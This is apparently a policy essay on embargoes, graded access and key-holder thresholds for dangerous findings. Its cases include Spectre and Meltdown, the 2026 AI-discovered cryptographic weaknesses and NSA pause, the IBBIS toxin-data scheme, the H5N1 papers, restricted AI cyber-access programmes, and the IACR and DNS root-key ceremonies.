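The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in computer processors, involved many more parties. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and carries them out early. It discards the results if the prediction was wrong, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a malicious program can use them to work out passwords or keys that it isn't allowed to read. Most computers and phones were vulnerable to at least one version.

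Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The chipmakers couldn't fix the flaws alone, because operating systems, browsers and cloud services also needed changes. The group that knew grew to include Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers. AMD later told Congress that Google had extended the 90-day deadline twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January.

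The flaw stayed secret for 216 days. It became public six days earlier than planned, largely because Linux developers work in public. They had to post a large, urgent change to the core of the system, which they could present as a defence against an older and milder attack. Outsiders wondered why anyone would accept such a slowdown for so little protection. On 26 December, an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change, and mentioned the kind of early memory access that the chips did not allow. The technology site The Register reported the outline of the flaw on 2 January, outside researchers began to reproduce it, and the companies published the next day.

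Many people who had to deal with the flaws had no warning. Intel told Congress that it had not informed the US government because it saw no sign that attackers were exploiting the flaws, but The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba. Smaller cloud companies, the developers of the OpenBSD operating system and CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public did. CERT/CC's first public notice advised people to replace their processors, but it soon changed this advice to installing updates. Insiders also made mistakes despite their long preparation. In late January, Intel told customers to stop installing an update that made some machines restart unexpectedly.

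Telling more people would have avoided some of this, but any of them could have leaked the secret. If each insider independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent with 20 insiders and about 39 percent with 100. Sharing a finding in stages reduces this risk, because people who need a month to prepare don't have to be told seven months ahead.

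A secret can also get out through independent discovery. Teams at Graz University of Technology in Austria and the German company Cyberus Technology each discovered Meltdown on their own before the embargo ended.

### Findings that nobody can patch

An AI finding can resemble an ordinary software flaw. If a prompt gets dangerous instructions out of a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can block that prompt for everyone. If a model's weights are public, the developer can release a safer version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

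The people who can reduce the danger often work outside AI development. In 2023, researchers led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software DNA companies use to screen orders would often miss them. They told the software's makers in confidence and worked with them for about ten months on a patch. When the work was published in *Science* in 2025, the improved software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to stay toxic. This is encouraging, but here a few suppliers could reduce the danger by updating their software, whereas in the pathogen example the remedy may be a vaccine that takes years.

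Outsiders are also more likely to rediscover an AI finding than a secret software flaw. In 2017, RAND estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7 percent of secret software flaws in a year, while *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, put the figure at 15 to 20 percent. Even at 20 percent, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is only about 5 percent. If rival models instead take an average of four months to reach a dangerous capability, and the chance stays the same each month until they do, there is a 53 percent chance that someone else has it within three months and a 95 percent chance within a year.

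The 90-day deadline used for software flaws doesn't transfer directly to AI findings. It puts useful pressure on a vendor who can write a patch, but if no patch is possible, publishing on day 90 mostly helps attackers. Keeping everything secret until a remedy exists is also risky, since another lab may reach the same capability long before then. It makes more sense to set a deadline for issuing a warning than for publishing the method, so that the people who have to prepare can start while the prompts stay secret.

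### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026, AI developers faced this choice over the encryption that protects the internet, because their models had begun to find weaknesses in its mathematics as well as errors in the programs that use it. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its model Mythos Preview had developed with little human help, for about $100,000 each.

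One attack was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for NIST's next set of post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. In 60 hours, the model found a hidden symmetry that halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher for data. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks of the same kind, but it works only on a weakened version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling and is still far too slow to carry out.

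Neither attack endangered a system in use, and Anthropic handled both much as researchers handle software flaws. It showed the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of its results, and alerted NIST's public mailing list when it published. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found an attack with immediate real-world consequences.

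The question of embargoes may already have been urgent. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration and the leading labs had been in private talks since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some leading cryptographers outside the labs also grew worried in the autumn, after OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model.

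The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also asked them to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with it. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography.

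On 2 December, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publicly warned in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry to upgrade quickly. The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum methods at once. Its guidance listed several cryptographic methods to find and remove, including some that websites widely use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day.

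Officials did not say which older methods were weaker than people had thought. On 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that British officials, briefed by the NSA, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

On 5 December, the two companies published a joint statement on Anthropic's website (2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact timelines of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models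 from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027.

The statement did not mention a pause. The next day, Reuters reported (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. One of its two anonymous sources said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's research came to a near-standstill in November. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI did not comment on the pause. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether every lab had complied. A pause at all three is therefore likely but unconfirmed, and its scope is unknown.

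### What the secrecy cost

The embargo kept the methods secret for at least several weeks, but concealing which systems were at risk was harder. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Soghoian (2026) describes how people tried to work this out. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's list that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which are commonly used to secure websites, without a quantum computer. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word more loosely than most people. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and could not give all the details, but he advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, another common method, were affected. Tsai (2026)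 collects his posts in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, instead linked the warning to papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November about the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. The companies later said the two were unrelated. The mistake could have done real harm by making people distrust the systems they were supposed to adopt. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

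Soghoian worries mainly that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that costs more and breaks important systems. This worry has some merit, although a detailed warning could also have caused panic. Knowing which method is weakest would greatly help a bank decide which of its thousand systems to replace first, while an attacker would learn much less from the method's name than from the attack itself. Publishing the name would still carry some risk, because other labs would know where to point their models. But the guidance had already narrowed the search for readers as expert as Valsorda, so by December withholding the name probably disadvantaged ordinary defenders more than skilled attackers.

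### Should the research stop?

Restricting publication is less controversial than restricting research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, especially while others need time to prepare, but she objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a few labs or one country will keep a mathematical idea to themselves. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

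One argument for restriction is that repairs are slow. The US government's deadline for moving its own systems to post-quantum methods is 2030, and spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them once they have an attack. Someone could steal any new attack that a lab discovers before the deadline, and according to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could do so. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how this research proceeds and who sees what, because code-breaking is a "huge national security issue".

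Both sides make assumptions about how soon others will find the same weaknesses. Two labs found them separately within months, which suggests that any group with a good enough model could find them too. One of the Reuters sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If both figures are right and Chinese labs have kept working, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead. Soghoian, who told Reuters that no one can "maintain a monopoly over math", expects the effort to fail for this reason.

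A short pause to tighten security is easier to justify than an open-ended one because it gives a lab time to protect what it already has and does little harm to defenders. A long pause leaves defenders unaware of weaknesses that a foreign lab may already be exploiting. The balance would change if American labs were years ahead, or if thieves were more likely to obtain the attack than rivals were to rediscover it.

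Reuters reports that, in addition to a pause, the NSA has proposed security clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users can do with models, and a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. The clearances would be hard on the many foreign experts at American labs. The government could even classify some non-American cryptographers' own work, so that they could no longer read it.

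Giving the NSA a first look would make it an unusual coordinator. CERT/CC has no use for the flaws it receives, but the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and might want a weakness to stay unfixed for a while. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws its agencies know about, but Soghoian considers that process biased. The December warning is some evidence against this suspicion, since the NSA urged everyone to abandon the vulnerable methods. VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than even the companies expected.

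The arrangement has no publicly announced date or event that would require the companies to name the affected methods. With software flaws, the finder can publish alone when time runs out, which makes the deadline credible. OpenAI and Anthropic consult the government closely on what to disclose and when. They might hesitate to publish over the NSA's objection, since the government's export-control directive in June led Anthropic to switch off two newly released models.

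### Proving a finding without revealing it

Under an embargo, outsiders also have to take the finders' word for what they found. A lab might exaggerate a finding to win attention, or later change its account of what it knew and when. Cryptography can partly address both problems.

A hash commitment lets a lab prove later what it knew on a certain date. The lab writes its report, adds a long random number, and publishes the hash of the two together. Nobody can work back from the hash to the report. When the lab publishes the report and the number, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. The random number matters when the secret is short. If a lab hashed only the name of a broken encryption method, without a random number, a reader could hash the few dozen plausible names and see which one matched.

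A commitment does not show that the report is true, because a lab could commit to a false one. For some attacks, a simple demonstration is enough. If a lab has a practical way to break a type of key, outsiders can create fresh keys and ask the lab to break them. The HAWK attack could pass such a test at the smallest key size. The AES attack would take too long to run, and two of Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

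A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without telling them why. The toy numbers from the section on secret sharing can illustrate a simple version. A lab wants to prove that it knows the secret power, 11, that turns 8 into the public number 23, modulo 103. The steps are:

1. The lab picks a random number, say 6, and sends 8⁶, which is 9.
2. The evaluator replies with a random challenge, say 5.
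3. The lab sends its random number plus the challenge times the secret: 6 + 5 × 11 = 61, which is 10 modulo 17.
4. The evaluator checks that 8¹⁰ equals 9 × 23⁵. Both are 93, so the lab passes.

A lab that did not know the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which would work one time in 17. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing is practically impossible. The evaluator learns nothing about the secret, because the random 6 disguises it. Anyone could fake a convincing record of the exchange by choosing the 5 and the 10 first and then calculating the 9 that fits them. The evaluator can trust the exchange only because the lab had to send the 9 before it saw the challenge.

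With more work, the same idea can cover any statement that a computer program can check. In March 2026, Google Quantum AI and outside collaborators used it to support an estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could, in minutes, break the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. Earlier estimates were about 20 times higher. The researchers kept their improved quantum circuit secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had a circuit of the stated size that worked on test inputs. Readers could therefore check the central claim without getting instructions for an attack. The proof did not cover the engineering assumptions behind the estimate of 500,000, and a bug in the checking program could in principle allow a false claim to pass.

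OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps do something similar for their weaknesses, although the statement they proved might identify the vulnerable method. It would be harder for the lab in the pathogen example, because a program can check whether a circuit computes the right answer, but only an expert can judge whether a model's instructions would work in a laboratory. Running a large model inside a zero-knowledge proof also takes an extreme amount of computation. A secure enclave can give similar assurance about which test produced which score with much less computation, if the reader trusts the chip's manufacturer.

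### Whom the law requires developers to tell

A developer could also keep a finding entirely to itself instead of placing it under an embargo. California and the European Union (EU) have begun to limit this option.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but gives signatories a recognised way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models.

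| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, for some incidents, national authorities |
| Test results for a new model | A public summary from large developers, which may leave out sensitive details | A detailed report to the AI Office, with only a summary for the public where needed |
| Risks from models used inside the company | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, from large developers | Part of the company's continuous risk assessment |
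| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A dangerous finding is usually not an incident, so the incident deadlines don't apply to it. SB 53's definition of an incident covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A test showing that a model could help make a pathogen fits none of these. The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 probably don't either, since nobody is known to have used them. The EU's detailed report is due around the time a model reaches the market, but the labs found the weaknesses with models they had not released. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have told the US government about the weaknesses voluntarily.

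Researchers have proposed that finding a dangerous capability should trigger a duty to report it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) adapts the procedure for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Developers and outside testers would report a dangerous capability to a government coordinator, which would pass serious cases to agencies and companies able to prepare a defence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers also report to other developers and independent experts, with different details for each. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

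Reporting to several bodies makes it harder for any one of them to bury a finding. The lab, the evaluator and the government office could limit the risk of leaks by giving most recipients only the summary. On the first day, the evaluator and the office would learn what the model can do. After 14 days the summary would go automatically to the health agency and to other AI developers, and after 90 days a shorter version would go to the public. The prompts would stay encrypted throughout under the 2-of-3 rule. To delay a step, the office would need another key-holder's consent and have to name a new date.

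## Committees that decide who may see a dangerous result

Some vaccine makers and safety researchers would have good reasons to read the encrypted prompts, and the three key-holders would need a fair way to decide who may. One way is graded access, in which the public gets the conclusion and the data goes only to people vetted by a committee outside the group that made the finding. Unlike an embargo, which ends for everyone at once, graded access can continue for decades, with the committee deciding each request separately.

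### The protein paper and IBBIS

The main example so far is the Microsoft-led study of redesigned toxins, which the DNA-screening industry kept secret while it patched its software. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues started with 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins, mostly subject to export controls, and ten came from viruses. They used AI tools to produce hundreds or thousands of altered versions of each, then recorded which versions the screening software flagged. The study therefore produced a list of possible toxins that marked which ones DNA companies would miss.

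In a 2025 Microsoft podcast, Wittmann recalls that the main screening tools had a patch within a week or two and that the team wrote the paper within a month, but then spent one and a half to two years deciding what it should contain. Some of the experts the team consulted thought that nobody should ever share such information because the consequences could be catastrophic, while others thought it was necessary for building defences. The Tech (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work.

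The team's answer was to give the hazardous material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. For each kind of data, the team asked how much publication would help an attacker who already had the public design tools. Data that added little went into the paper, so the version that *Science* published in October 2025 contains much more than the preprint of December 2024. The team sorted the rest into three tiers:

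| Restricted material | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|
| The altered protein sequences | It saves the work of setting up the design tools |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | It also shows which designs might get past a DNA company |
| The computer code | It provides a ready-made system for producing new designs |

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says in the podcast that the process borrows from the checks DNA companies make on their customers. It focuses on reasons to refuse someone. A person with a recognisable employer, or a good explanation for not having one, should usually get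 access if they have a reason to want it. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, and they can dispute the reasons.

These criteria are better at stopping strangers than insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Someone in his position could have named a respected employer and described a plausible project to IBBIS.

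The committee also has some ties to the study. Alexanian co-wrote the paper, and Horvitz, another co-author, arranged the endowment that pays for the scheme. A researcher who wanted the data to challenge the paper might prefer a reviewer with no stake in it, though these ties give IBBIS no obvious reason to admit dangerous people.

### If the custodian closes or the danger passes

The endowment is meant to fund the scheme permanently, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Without a successor, the data might become unavailable to everyone or sit on an unmaintained server. Even a well-funded scheme can have too few reviewers. PhysioNet, an archive of medical data that also vets its users, warned in *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) that staffing changes would probably cause significant delays.

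IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk subsides, but it may be hard to tell when that has happened. A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether an attacker could get past the patched software by ordering a gene in short pieces. The researchers cut 5,505 altered sequences into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four screening tools reliably detected fragments only 50 DNA letters long without further changes. Newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones.

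This suggests many of the original sequences are less useful to an attacker than they were in 2023. But the team had picked sequences that at least three of the four screening tools already flagged at full length, so the test provides little evidence about the ones that had got through. The screening tools also flagged fewer fragments as the designs became less like natural proteins. Wittmann and colleagues think today's design tools mostly can't produce working proteins different enough to exploit this, but they expect screening of this kind to become less effective as design tools improve. They put the data from the new study under IBBIS's control as well.

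A hazard can shrink after a patch and grow again when attackers get better tools. Since nobody can take back declassified data, it would be sensible for IBBIS to decide whether to declassify each tier separately. It could publish the sequences that every major screening tool now catches and keep the code restricted for longer.

There seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied to IBBIS, how many it has refused or how long it takes to decide. A leading journal agreed to publish because of the scheme, but outsiders can't yet judge how well it serves the researchers who need the data. Other access schemes can be very slow. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests for large platforms' internal data under the EU's Digital Services Act. The process opened in October 2025, and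 by 20 May 2026 nobody had received any data. IBBIS should be quicker because it already holds its material and doesn't have to get it from a reluctant company.

### The bird flu papers

An earlier attempt at graded access never took effect. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

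The US government, which had helped to fund both projects, consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could only give advice. In December 2011, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals were willing to consider the cuts but wanted the government to set up a way for scientists with a legitimate need to get the missing details.

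No such channel ever opened. Someone would have had to hold the details, decide who qualified for access and settle disputes while two finished papers waited for publication. Laboratories that monitored flu in countries such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam had a strong claim to the details because they were the most likely to encounter a dangerous strain first. Governments that supplied virus samples to the rest of the world would also have resented being shut out of the results. Under American law, export controls could cover unpublished details that officials sent to foreign scientists, and a freedom-of-information request might force the government to release them to anyone. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that nobody could build a workable system quickly and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

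When the board met again in March 2012, both teams had revised their papers and the members had heard a classified briefing. They voted 18 to 0 for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's. The majority judged that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone to cause harm and that the results could improve flu monitoring. The lack of a way to share the details only with flu laboratories probably mattered too. In December, members could recommend withholding the details from the public in the belief that those laboratories would still get them, but by March this would have kept them from nearly everyone.

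Fouchier then also needed a licence from the Dutch government, which treated sending the manuscript to *Science* as an export of sensitive technology under EU rules. Fouchier argued that the rules exempt basic research, but applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, and an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether such papers need a licence. The American board and the journals had spent months negotiating a release condition without planning for a Dutch veto.

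### Why the protein scheme got started

The protein team had several advantages over the flu researchers. It found a willing custodian before publication and proposed the restrictions itself, so nobody had to impose them. IBBIS is private, so it is not subject to the freedom-of-information requests that worried American officials. The team also restricted less. A reader of the *Science* paper can follow the argument and see most of the evidence, whereas the board in 2011 wanted to remove the core of both flu papers.

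It also helped that the DNA companies had their patches more than a year before the paper came out, so the people with the most urgent need did not have to apply to a committee. For H5N1 there was no patch to distribute, and the flu laboratories needed the same details that the board wanted to restrict.

The stakes were also lower, because a toxin harms only the people it reaches, while a flu virus that spreads easily between people could cause a pandemic. A leak that the protein team could tolerate might be unacceptable for a virus, so the protein scheme is only weak evidence that graded access would have worked for the flu papers or would work for an AI-designed virus.

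An AI lab can copy the most useful of these advantages by choosing a custodian before it has anything to deposit. They could agree in advance on the tiers, the reviewers and the licences that foreign readers would need. The custodian also has to remain active, which even an official body can fail to do. The US biosecurity board later went about two years without meeting. Agreeing on the tiers may be the hardest part. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, a co-author of the protein paper, told a US National Academies workshop that researchers need more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. Without such norms, two careful committees could put the same dataset in different tiers.

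### Restricted models

An AI model can raise the same problem on a larger scale, because thousands of people may have good reasons to use it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter) proposes different levels of access to AI tools for biology, with criteria for deciding whether a user is legitimate. The leading developers already run programmes of this kind in cybersecurity.

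Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations, but not the public, access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The members were about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. It chose the members mainly by how many people depend on their software.

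OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and is much more open. Individuals can apply by proving their identity, and companies can request access for whole teams. Users who provide more evidence that they work in cyber defence can get models that refuse fewer security requests. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

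| | IBBIS | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | An expert committee | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who can get in | Researchers with a suitable purpose | Selected organisations | Verified individuals and teams |
| What they receive | Data or code to keep | Remote use of a model | Remote use of a model |
| What the provider can take back | Very little | Future use | Future use |

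Both companies chose their own members at the start. This is quick, but it leaves an excluded applicant with no independent body to appeal to and lets a developer favour its best customers. The US government became a second gatekeeper in June, when it decided which customers could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials have no sales at stake, but they may favour domestic companies over foreign ones that need the same protection.

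The two programmes are prone to different mistakes. Glasswing's short list was easier to check, but it could leave out a volunteer who maintains a small program that much of the internet relies on. OpenAI can reach that volunteer, but it knows less about each user. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is malicious and vetting catches 90 percent of them. With 50 applicants, the chance that a malicious one gets in is about 0.5 percent. With 10,000 applicants, one gets in on average. An identity check may still deter malicious applicants, since the company would know whom to report, but it can't show what an applicant intends.

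Vetting the members also doesn't stop people who get access another way. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission, through an outside contractor's systems. The group was reportedly curious about the model and did not use it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. The episode may overlap with the case of the data-labelling contractors who obtained a key to the same model. In either case, choosing about 50 organisations carefully did not prevent the access, because the weak spot was a supplier that was not on the list.

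### How the risk grows with each recipient

A list of 50 organisations also understates how many people could cause a leak, since each organisation may give dozens of employees access. If each of m people independently has a chance p of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. The table uses an invented figure of 0.1 percent for p. Its last column shows how reliable each person would have to be to keep the yearly chance of a leak at 10 percent.

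| People with access | Chance of a leak within a year | Highest p that keeps the total at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.05% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.21% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.011% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.002% |

To keep the same risk of a leak, a programme with 5,000 users would need people 500 times as reliable as one with ten, and no background check is that good. A developer that runs a large programme should therefore assume that some access will leak, and concentrate on detecting leaks and revoking the access involved. If many users rely on the same contractor, leaks will tend to happen together, which makes a year without any leak more likely but a bad year much worse.

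Cutting off access works for a model that people use remotely, but not for a finding they have already read. Suppose IBBIS admitted ten new readers at the start of each year, and each reader had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the finding in that year and every year after. The chance of a leak would be 1 percent in the first year but about 42 percent over ten years, because 100 people would know the finding by the tenth year. If each year's readers forgot the finding when the next ten arrived, the ten-year chance would be less than 10 percent. Remote access to a model comes close to this, although users would still know about any software flaws the model had already found.

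Adding recipients also increases protection, but each new one usually adds less than the last. The makers of the main operating systems and browsers can protect billions of people by fixing their own products, while the thousandth member of a programme will usually protect far fewer. The committee should stop adding people when the next one would add more risk than protection. In the pathogen example, telling five vaccine makers which step the model helps with might be worthwhile, but telling a hundred would add little further protection and make a leak more likely.

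Some applicants don't need to see the material. A company that has written new screening software mainly wants to know how many of the altered proteins it catches. IBBIS could run the software on its own computers and return only the score, so no one else would read the sequences. Like SecureDNA, IBBIS would have to limit repeated queries, in this case from companies submitting slightly different versions of their software.

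## Required approvers who never met or lost their keys

A committee can vet readers only if it meets, and a split key can be used only if enough holders still have their shares. Outside AI, approvers have lost their keys or been unable to travel, and some approver posts have stayed empty for years. When this happens, the material stays locked or the people in charge find a way around the rule.

### The cryptographers' election

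The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its officers with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts every ballot. Members voted from 17 October to 16 November 2025 to fill seven posts. Three trustees each held a share of the decryption key, and all three shares were needed to read the result. Two trustees supplied their shares, but the third had permanently lost theirs. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the statement in which the society calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

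The IACR voided the election and started another on 21 November with the same candidates and voters. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that it also replaced the trustee who had resigned, lowered the threshold to two out of three, and promised clearer written procedures.

The society had required all three keys so that no two trustees could secretly agree to read people's votes, and the lower 2-of-3 threshold gives up that protection. In a comment under Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), a reader suggested five trustees with a threshold of three, which would still prevent any two from reading the votes and would let the society count them even after losing two keys. A 3-of-5 rule also leads to fewer lockouts than 2-of-3, as the earlier comparison of thresholds showed. But the society would have to find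 two more people it trusts, and might need different software. Speakers on the podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) say that Helios had no built-in way to decrypt with only some of the trustees.

The rerun delayed the society by about five weeks, a minor setback because its members could vote again. The pathogen appendix might be harder to recover. If its key-holders lost too many shares and nobody had kept an unencrypted copy, the lab would have to repeat its tests, which it could do only if it still had the model and someone who remembered how to prompt it.

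A lost key is also hard to distinguish from a withheld one. A government office that opposed release could claim to have lost its key, and the lab and the evaluator would struggle to prove otherwise.

### The internet's root key

The managers of the internet's naming system have planned for absent key-holders in more detail than most. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into numerical addresses. Its top level is the root zone, a file listing the servers responsible for endings such as .com and .nl. Digital signatures let computers check that the answers they receive are genuine, and the chain of signatures starts with a single root key. IANA, which manages the root for the non-profit organisation ICANN, stores this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. About every three months, it holds a filmed ceremony at one of the sites, where it uses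 the root key to sign the working keys for a future quarter.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets one threshold for signing and another for recovery:

- **Signing:** three of seven outside key-holders must take part. They come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.
- **Recovery:** if every device fails, five of seven outside share-holders must help to decrypt a backup of the root key.

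It makes sense for signing to require fewer people than recovery. Signing happens often and has a deadline, so a lockout would be damaging. Recovery should almost never happen, and people with enough recovery shares and a stolen backup could rebuild the root key somewhere else. If each person is independently absent 5 percent of the time, a 3-of-7 rule fails about once in 166,000 attempts and a 5-of-7 rule about once in 270.

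The signing threshold depends less on cryptography than it seems to. Each outsider holds a metal key to a safe-deposit box at the site, rather than a secret number, and the box contains a smart card that helps to activate the device. All the cards have the same PIN, which IANA publishes in its policy. Staff can therefore reach a card by drilling open its box, and they did so for two key-holders who resigned. Davies (2020), who runs IANA, explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the main aim is to prevent undetected access, and that IANA can replace the root key if it detects unauthorised access.

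On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, workers tried to replace an old lock on one of the site's two safes. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. A locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days to drill the safe open, partly because the work triggered its defences against burglars.

Meanwhile, the outside key-holders had flights to catch. One of them recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that three, exactly the number required, could stay a few more days. They held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February. The delay did no harm because IANA signs well before it needs the signatures. A group that has to approve an urgent warning would have much less time to spare.

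### A ceremony without its key-holders

Two months later, the safe worked but the key-holders could not reach it, because the COVID-19 pandemic had stopped most international travel. The figure of once in 166,000 attempts holds only if absences are independent, but the travel bans affected nearly everyone at once. IANA had spread its key-holders around the world to make collusion harder. Davies writes that in this kind of emergency, such dispersal "is basically your worst enemy".

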